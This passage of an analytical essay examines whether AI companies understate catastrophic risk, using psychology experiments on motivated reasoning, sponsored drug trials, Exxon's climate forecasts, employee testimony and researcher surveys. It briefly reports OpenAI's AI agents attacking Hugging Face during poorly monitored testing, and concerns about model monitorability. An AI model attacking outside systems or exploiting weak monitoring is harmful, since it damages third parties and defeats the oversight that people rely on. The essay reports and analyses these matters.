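The 1997 experiment tested whether listing the weaknesses in their own case would reduce bias among 49 pairs of MBA students. Without this step, the plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, or 71% of the actual award. When both players had to list weaknesses first, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. With so few pairs, the true reduction in the gap could be anything from about $3,000 to $31,000. In earlier work, the same researchers had told people about the bias, which had no effect. People expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A safety team that has read about motivated reasoning may therefore be no better protected against it than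 one that hasn't, though having the team write out the case against a launch might help.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. As in the original, people who knew their side before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because bias in how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. The bias probably exists, but the original experiment seems to have exaggerated its consequences.

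### Auditors and hired agents

An AI company's safety evaluator is more like an auditor than a litigant, because people expect litigants to take sides but expect auditors to be neutral about the firm that pays them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the rules didn't clearly settle whether a company's accounting was acceptable. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. This difference was statistically significant, but a related difference in how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items was not. Because the cases had no clear answer, nobody can say which group was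 nearer the truth. But the auditors had good reason to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

The auditors may have believed their verdicts, or they may have been trying to please an imaginary client. To find out which, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that no client would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

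The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This is motivated reasoning or something very like it, since a slanted private figure could only lose them money. They also had little idea how biased they were. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's.

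Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for more work from the client. The arrangement did not significantly affect their private valuations. In a third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and the two sides still differed by $5.2 million. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the agents had got to know their clients, or had met them at all.

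Hinton said that companies' money sways their employees. These results suggest that belonging to a side may be enough to bias people, in which case the Anthropic founders' pledges to give away most of their shares would reduce the bias less than one might hope. But the evidence that money made no difference is weak. The second experiment split 56 agents among six combinations of side and pay, about nine in each, too few to detect a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, while an engineer's shares can be worth millions.

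Part of the gap may have arisen because each agent had just read the client's own valuation, which averaged $21.4 million for sellers and $12.3 million for buyers. That figure could have influenced an agent's estimate even if the agent had no wish to favor the client. Moore and colleagues found that an agent's side still mattered after they controlled for the client's figure. New employees at an AI company would face both influences at once, since they join a side and start hearing their colleagues' estimates every day. Carlsmith worried about both before he moved to Anthropic.

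### Telling people about the conflict

Readers of a company's safety report know who wrote it and could correct for the company's interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people make this kind of correction, using 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely before sending the estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one version, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser earned more from high guesses. Each adviser also gave the experimenters a personal estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

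| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's personal estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the increase, and their guesses became less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated because they expected a discount, and that they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. The undisclosed conflict did not make the guesses less accurate, but only because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice happened to correct for that.

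The top row of the table, which matters most for the charge against AI companies, shows that the advisers' personal estimates hardly moved. The differences between them are not statistically significant. These advisers knew they were exaggerating, which is close to lying, whereas the agents in the company-sale experiments had largely persuaded themselves. This difference may be because the value of a jar of coins leaves less room for argument than the value of a company. If so, motivated reasoning should be a greater danger than lying in judgments about AI catastrophe, which leave more room for argument than either.

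Later work supports the 2005 finding that people correct too little for biased advice, but not the finding that disclosure makes advisers worse. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' task online. Their average error, measured against the estimates of well-informed advisers with no stake, rose from $4.85 to $6.49 when a disclosure accompanied the advice. But Robertson wrote the advice himself, using the averages from the original experiment, so he tested only how people respond to such advice, not how disclosure affects advisers. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, list three other studies in which disclosure improved the advice.

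Readers can also overcorrect for a conflict of interest. In six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler found that disclosing a conflict made people trust an adviser less even when the advice was demonstrably good. This is a problem for the last step of the argument from motive, that listeners should adjust every company statement about risk upward. Doing so penalises honest companies along with dishonest ones, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Sah and Feiler also found that people trust an adviser more when they learn that the advice goes against the adviser's own interest. A company that warns the public about AI can look like such an adviser, and people may then also put more trust in its claims about its own safeguards.

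In Robertson's experiments, having an unbiased adviser helped people more than anything else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends independent checks on AI companies' safety claims, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy.

### Who pays for the drug trial

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed drug and device studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' overall conclusions were also more favourable.

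This doesn't prove that sponsors distorted anything, because companies choose which trials to fund and may pick products they have good reason to think will work. But Lundh and colleagues also pooled six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their own results. The two agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83. Sponsors' skill at picking good drugs can't easily explain that difference, since each study's conclusions were judged against its own data.

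Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the sponsored studies' better results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a well-run trial can make a new drug look better than it is by comparing it with too small a dose of an old one. An AI company could do something similar by testing whether its model can help build a weapon but giving the testers little time and poor tools. Even if the company ran the test competently and reported it truthfully, the results would understate the danger.

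The review therefore shows a mixture of selective disclosure and motivated reasoning, in unknown proportions. It also suggests a check that outsiders could make on AI companies without seeing secret documents. They could give one group of experts only the test results from a batch of system cards and another group only the conclusions, then see whether the second group is more reassured.

### What Exxon knew

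Outsiders can rarely compare a company's private assessment of a danger with its public statements. They could with Exxon, because in 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been. According to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, they went through more than 100 reports that Exxon scientists produced between 1977 and 2014, and found 12 documents with projections they could compare with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate.

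In a conference summary, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that Exxon's projections were at least as skilful as those of academic and government scientists, and that the company's researchers had correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, however, Supran faults the company's public statements for, among other things, exaggerating uncertainties, "mythologizing global cooling" and feigning ignorance about whether human-caused warming would be measurable.

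Exxon is the clearest example here of a company saying less than it knew. Its conduct falls somewhere between selective disclosure and lying, and deciding where would require knowing what each spokesman had read. The case is also evidence against a crude version of the argument from motive. Exxon paid its scientists for decades, and they still reached accurate conclusions about the climate. The distortion came later, between their reports and what the public was told. An AI company could similarly employ excellent, candid safety researchers and still mislead people about what they had found.

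However, researchers studied Exxon's forecasts because its memos already looked damning, and a company whose private and public statements matched would not have attracted the same attention. The case shows that a large firm can understate a danger for decades, but it can't be used to estimate how many firms do so.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Critics of AI companies most readily compare them to tobacco companies, but the comparison is poor in one respect, because several AI companies volunteer that their technology could be catastrophic. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that American cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He adds that nuclear companies always played down the risk of reactor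 disasters.

Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies warn of catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is mainly the timing. A 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the companies' warnings, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. But AI also became far more capable in those two years, which would have alarmed politicians whatever the companies said.

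He also gives an example that supports the opposite argument. When Meta and YouTube faced claims in 2026 that they had designed addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both build frontier AI, so two frontier AI companies still use the tobacco industry's defence when one of their products is on trial. A case about social media is weak evidence on catastrophic AI risk, but it fits the prediction that companies will talk more freely about AI in general than about what they sell.

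Another difference is that Exxon's scientists had a definite forecast for the company to contradict, about 0.2°C of warming per decade, while no AI company has a comparable forecast of catastrophe. An AI company could repeat Exxon's conduct only where it has something equally definite to conceal, such as a bad test result or a log of incidents. The comparison with drug trials is limited in the same way, because trials end in a count of patients. Tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also have measurable outcomes, so the comparison is reasonable for them, but there is no such measure for the chance that AI escapes human control.

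The size of the bias is even harder to apply to AI companies. Auditors approved a client's accounts about 1.4 times as often as an investor's, sellers' agents valued a company about 1.26 times as highly as the professors did, and sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to favour the product. These figures measure different things, and none can be used to correct an estimate of the probability of disaster. They do suggest that having a stake usually shifts people's judgment without reversing it. But the agents were valuing one company from one packet of information, while guesses about AI catastrophe vary enormously, so a similar stake could shift an estimate much further.

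The same bias could also raise estimates of risk. In the experiments, each person had one obvious side. An AI company's safety researcher works for the company but may feel answerable to a safety team whose job is to find dangers, or to friends outside who are afraid of the technology. If people lean toward those they feel they are working for, evaluators who report to the head of safety should estimate higher risk than evaluators who report to the head of product, even at the same company and on the same pay.

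None of these experiments tested people who build or evaluate AI, but the auditors' experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could tell half of a group of evaluators that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, then ask them all to judge from the same test logs whether a model was safe to release. If the researchers chose an older model whose dangerous abilities were already well known, they could also see which group judged more accurately, which was not possible with the auditors' cases.

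## What current and former employees have said

Some current and former employees of AI companies have criticized their employers, often for inadequate safety work. That is a different charge from understating risk. A company that tests its models badly and says so is reckless, but it isn't misleading anyone. An employee's account of poor safety work is evidence of understatement only if it contradicts something the company told outsiders.

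### OpenAI in 2024

For years it was hard to know what OpenAI's former staff thought of the company, because many had agreed never to criticise it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, notes that he spoke out even though OpenAI had initially attached conditions to his equity.

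Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed the company to do this. Within days OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and dropped the terms from its exit paperwork. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

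Companies use non-disparagement clauses to prevent embarrassment of every kind, so OpenAI's use of them doesn't show that it was hiding anything about catastrophic risk. But outsiders who didn't know about the agreements would have taken the silence of people who left before May 2024 as a sign of contentment, when some of those people may only have been protecting their shares.

Jan Leike resigned in the same month. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was well placed to know his team's resources, though most of his complaint is about inadequate safety work rather than understated risk. But in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by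 then, and Fortune reported after Leike left that the team never received it. If that is right, outsiders thought OpenAI was better prepared than its staff did. That is a kind of understatement, because the company made a future danger look better controlled than it was.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Later that month the company set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within two weeks of leaving. That gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI, although journalists can check a promise of computing power with other people, as Fortune did.

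The best-known statement by employees is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024 by 13 people, including Kokotajlo. According to TIME, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Hinton and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter accuses AI companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It says they held a lot of private information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were, but had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories didn't trust all of the companies to share it voluntarily. The letter comes closer than anything Leike wrote to accusing companies of understating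 risk, in this case by disclosing information selectively.

However, the letter doesn't name any finding that a company hid. Some signatories may have known of examples they couldn't give, since they also complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, but examples nobody gave can't be counted as evidence. The letter also states that AI companies had acknowledged the risks, including human extinction, so it doesn't accuse them of denying the general danger.

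The signatories wanted companies to make four promises: to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The last promise was the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide when a trade secret was dangerous enough to reveal. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one exists.

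OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to its new committee. Google DeepMind made no public comment. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms by then, but all four signatories who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

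William Saunders, another signatory who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, gave more concrete testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had repeatedly put fast deployment ahead of rigour, and he thought it might miss a dangerous ability in a future model.

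Saunders could have seen the weaknesses himself, and others noticed similar problems. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns about security practices internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Customers and officials could not see these weaknesses. But Saunders was mainly describing bad security. To show that OpenAI understated the risk, one would need to compare his account with what the company was saying about its security in the same months.

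### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Even a well-informed employee's resignation may reveal little. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in early 2026 after leading the team that researched its safeguards, and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Few people could have said more about whether Anthropic's public claims for its safeguards were accurate. His farewell letter warned of a world "in peril", but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

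Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On leaving, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself.

He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the risks well but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

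If Coxon is right about OpenAI, its staff may understate the risk sincerely, because of selection or motivated reasoning. If he is right about Anthropic, its staff see the danger clearly and go ahead anyway. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this behaviour, which involves no understatement. Both claims are a colleague's impressions of what other people feel. Coxon could observe how his co-workers talked and what they were rushing to build, but a pretraining researcher doesn't necessarily see the test results behind a safety report. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it was under.

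Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him publicly. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. As the head of alignment science, he would be among the first to know of such a plan. His 10% estimate, by contrast, is one well-informed man's opinion about the future, and nothing he could observe at work would settle it.

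In posts that Nolan quotes, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that nobody yet knows how to align AI dependably and that today's techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this was his impression of his colleagues, not a survey result. If money were the main influence on what people believe, we would expect senior staff to be less concerned, because they usually own more shares. But selection could explain the pattern, since Anthropic's earliest employees tended to join because they were frightened of AI, and many of them are now senior.

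Amodei was less direct, according to Nate Soares. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's criticism was not mainly of Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied.

Many employees besides Hubinger and Marks have raised concerns. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter had a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 letter. It shows that concern about the pace of development is common inside the companies and that many employees will admit to it. But the request was about what the companies should do, so someone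 could sign it while believing that every safety report their employer had published was accurate.

### A researcher on his own motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon, but waited until late November to explain why. He had joined in October 2024, researched ways of training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

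Zarkesh's account is unusual because he is describing his own bias. In his account, Anthropic's staff believe that the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, which makes it important to stay ahead and makes compromises on safety easier to justify. This argument works only if the rivals are untrustworthy, so staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI. Zarkesh also felt this pressure personally. He had been proud of his work, and the more he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns, the harder he found it to dismiss the possibility that the work had made the world worse.

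The bias Zarkesh describes made him too confident that Anthropic's existence was good for the world and too pessimistic about its competitors. Neither mistake requires a low estimate of the danger from AI, so the bias is less relevant to the charge of understatement than it sounds. A high estimate may even encourage both, since the case for having a responsible company at the front is strongest when the technology is deadly and everyone else is careless. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of hiding test results, and he credits it with doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of AI's risks.

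The same reasoning could still distort some statements about risk. Someone who needs to believe that Anthropic is the responsible AI company will probably be slow to notice that its safeguards are no better than OpenAI's. Zarkesh worries about a related problem in negotiations over how to slow AI development. He says that any scheme would face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic might struggle to tell its honest objections from its commercial ones.

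Zarkesh's account fits the bargaining experiments, in which people who knew about the bias still thought themselves immune. His biases were hard to see because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared them. He says he has since had hundreds of conversations with journalists, employees of other companies and people in AI safety. These people have loyalties too, and some of them compete with Anthropic. He may have replaced one set of biases with another, and he is no better able than anyone else to tell whether he has.

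### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

The most specific testimony of 2026 came from two unnamed OpenAI employees. The New York Times reported on 29 September that they had emailed top executives months before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, reproduces the start of the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). According to Marcus, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no new security measures.

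The two employees were describing a particular system at a particular time, and Times reporters saw their emails. Their warning is about inadequate safety work, but it may also help to show understatement. California is suing OpenAI over its alleged public assurances that it kept such tests under control. If OpenAI gave those assurances after the emails arrived, its own staff had already told executives that the assurances were doubtful. That would show that the company's statements were more confident than the evidence it had. It wouldn't quite prove lying, because executives at a large company get many warnings and may have thought these two employees were mistaken.

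Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, also suspect selective disclosure. In a letter to Altman, described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they complain that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, left out the employees' warnings. The omission would be much more serious if they had asked about monitoring than if they had asked about something else.

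Soon after the Times published its report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the same problems. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

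OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's own statements don't mention this.

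The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for opening an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They write that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then clicked on a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies for working with outsiders while those policies were still being written. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit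 to keeping their models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch it misbehaving. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company investigating a serious incident has good reason to want its staff to keep their messages with outsiders, and the letter doesn't discuss the disappearing messages. But OpenAI has made a damaging accusation against three people without saying what they did. Documents could settle most of the dispute. OpenAI could produce the rules that applied to Korbak in August and the messages that broke them, and the IT department presumably has a record of Wang's request.

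Even if the three researchers' version is entirely correct, they don't accuse OpenAI of understating risk in their letter. They praise the company's past openness, saying that staff could raise concerns and disagree freely until the previous week, and they describe the work with outside auditors that summer as among their proudest achievements. On monitorability, the technical issue that worries them most, they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had already publicly admitted this weakness in the company's safeguards, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

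The researchers are more concerned about what happens next. They say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to give METR and other auditors less access. If they are right, future disclosure could fall sharply, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. An employee who doesn't know which messages got Korbak dismissed will probably send fewer to outside evaluators, who would then learn less about the company's models even if nobody ordered a cover-up.

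### How far to trust the witnesses

People who resign in protest are a poor sample of the people who work at AI companies. Contented employees rarely publish their reasons for leaving, and most alarmed ones probably don't either. In the earlier example of five honest developers, the one who left was the most worried and estimated a 10% risk at about 26%. Thirteen signatures from companies with thousands of current and former staff are compatible with almost any view of what the typical employee thought in 2024.

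People who leave can also gain an interest in how the risk is seen. Kokotajlo now runs a group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and it would get less attention if the danger seemed small. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, but within a month he was due to testify to the New York City Council about AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). A dramatic exit can reach a huge audience. The blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Coxon's posts got 169 million views within five days, 28 times the number for Leike's resignation.

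Employees who stay have a more obvious stake. In a comment on Carlsmith's post explaining his move to Anthropic, someone who appears to work there said they had made a binding pledge to give half their shares to charity and had not yet been able to sell any. An employee in that position could lose a good deal if the company's value falls, and so could the charities. Former employees who keep vested shares have the same problem, at least until they sell, so criticizing the company may cost them money too.

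Self-selection is a much bigger problem for opinions than for facts. Kokotajlo and Coxon may be more pessimistic than their former colleagues, which is a reason for caution about their views on how likely a catastrophe is. But whether the two employees' emails to OpenAI's executives said what the Times reported doesn't depend on how unusual the senders were. The same is true of what Saunders reported about security weaknesses and Leike about computing power. These accounts also support each other to some extent. Over about four years, several people with different jobs described OpenAI as moving too fast for its security or monitoring to keep up. Although they may have influenced one another, they couldn't all have made up the attack on Hugging Face.

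Hubinger's statement is unusually credible because it was against his employer's interest. He made it under his own name, ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while running the team whose shortcomings he was describing. Some commentators called it marketing, which is just about conceivable for the 10% estimate, because a company may benefit if people think its technology is immensely powerful. Marketing is a much worse explanation for his admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning the systems it hopes to build.

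His candour is also evidence against the claim that AI companies silence their employees. If Anthropic had wanted staff to keep quiet about extinction before the share sale, Hubinger and Marks would have been taking a large risk, and they don't seem to have thought they were. This may not hold for less senior people or for other companies. None of the serving OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 gave their names, and the two employees who described their emails to the Times in 2026 stayed anonymous because the company hadn't authorised them to speak.

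How freely insiders speak may depend more on the subject than on the company. Hubinger, Marks and the 1,300 signatories of the July letter spoke openly about the dangers of AI in general or about future systems. The two anonymous employees and the three dismissed researchers were dealing with information about OpenAI's current models and its tests of them. There is an innocent reason for this, since every company guards information about its products more closely than its employees' opinions. But it means that the public hears least freely from insiders about current systems, where the economic models predict that companies will understate the risk, and most freely about general or future dangers, where companies have the least reason to do so.

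California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers from punishing staff who manage critical safety risks for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Federal law also protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither law was written to protect an employee who takes a concern about catastrophic risk to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

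## Risk estimates inside and outside the companies

Surveys might show what the typical employee of an AI company thinks, which individual witnesses can't. If pay lowers people's estimates of catastrophic risk, employees should give lower probabilities than people elsewhere with the same expertise and prior views. Few surveys record where respondents work, and fewer publish a comparison between employees and others.

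### The largest survey

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. In the broadest, they asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. For a version about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

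Researchers in industry and in academia both had a median of 5%. On a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, both groups also gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Researchers in industry gave a median of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, slightly higher than the 10% in academia. So if working in industry makes researchers more optimistic, it seems to raise their estimates of good outcomes more than it lowers their estimates of catastrophe.

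This is evidence against a large gap, but a small one could easily go unnoticed because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If loyalty lowered someone's estimate by a quarter, from 5% to 3.75%, they might still write 5%.

"Industry" is also a broad category. It includes a bank's data scientists as well as OpenAI's, and Grace and colleagues give no separate figure for frontier developers. Industry researchers were also less likely than academics to respond. In the paper's 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents. Nobody knows whether the industry researchers who didn't respond were more or less worried than those who did.

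Critics of the survey usually have the opposite concern, that people frightened of AI were keener to take part. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good defence of the overall figure, but for the comparison between employers it matters that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. Staff at frontier developers have probably thought about it more than most academics. If they gave 5%, they would match the average academic but be well below the academics most like them. However, 9% isn't clearly the right benchmark either, because worry may have led people to think about the subject.

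The survey is three years old, but researchers still treat it as the standard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for 241 AI models that were asked the same question.

### Newer surveys

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 rather than giving probabilities. On whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

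The difference between industry and academia fits the claim that companies understate risk, but it could easily be due to chance, since the sample had at most 18 people from industry. Responses to other statements did not fit the claim, as industry staff were less inclined than academics to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI or that safety work wastes time. The much larger difference between safety researchers and everyone else has little to do with pay at AI companies, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge.

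For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers generally saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

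The company researchers also said their managers encouraged them to discuss the danger. One contrasted this with academia, where people fear losing funding if they raise it, and a doctoral student thought that raising it could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics may therefore have career reasons to keep their own estimates low, so they are not a neutral group to compare company staff against. But the interviews produced no probabilities, and a researcher can expect AI to improve explosively and still believe it will turn out well.

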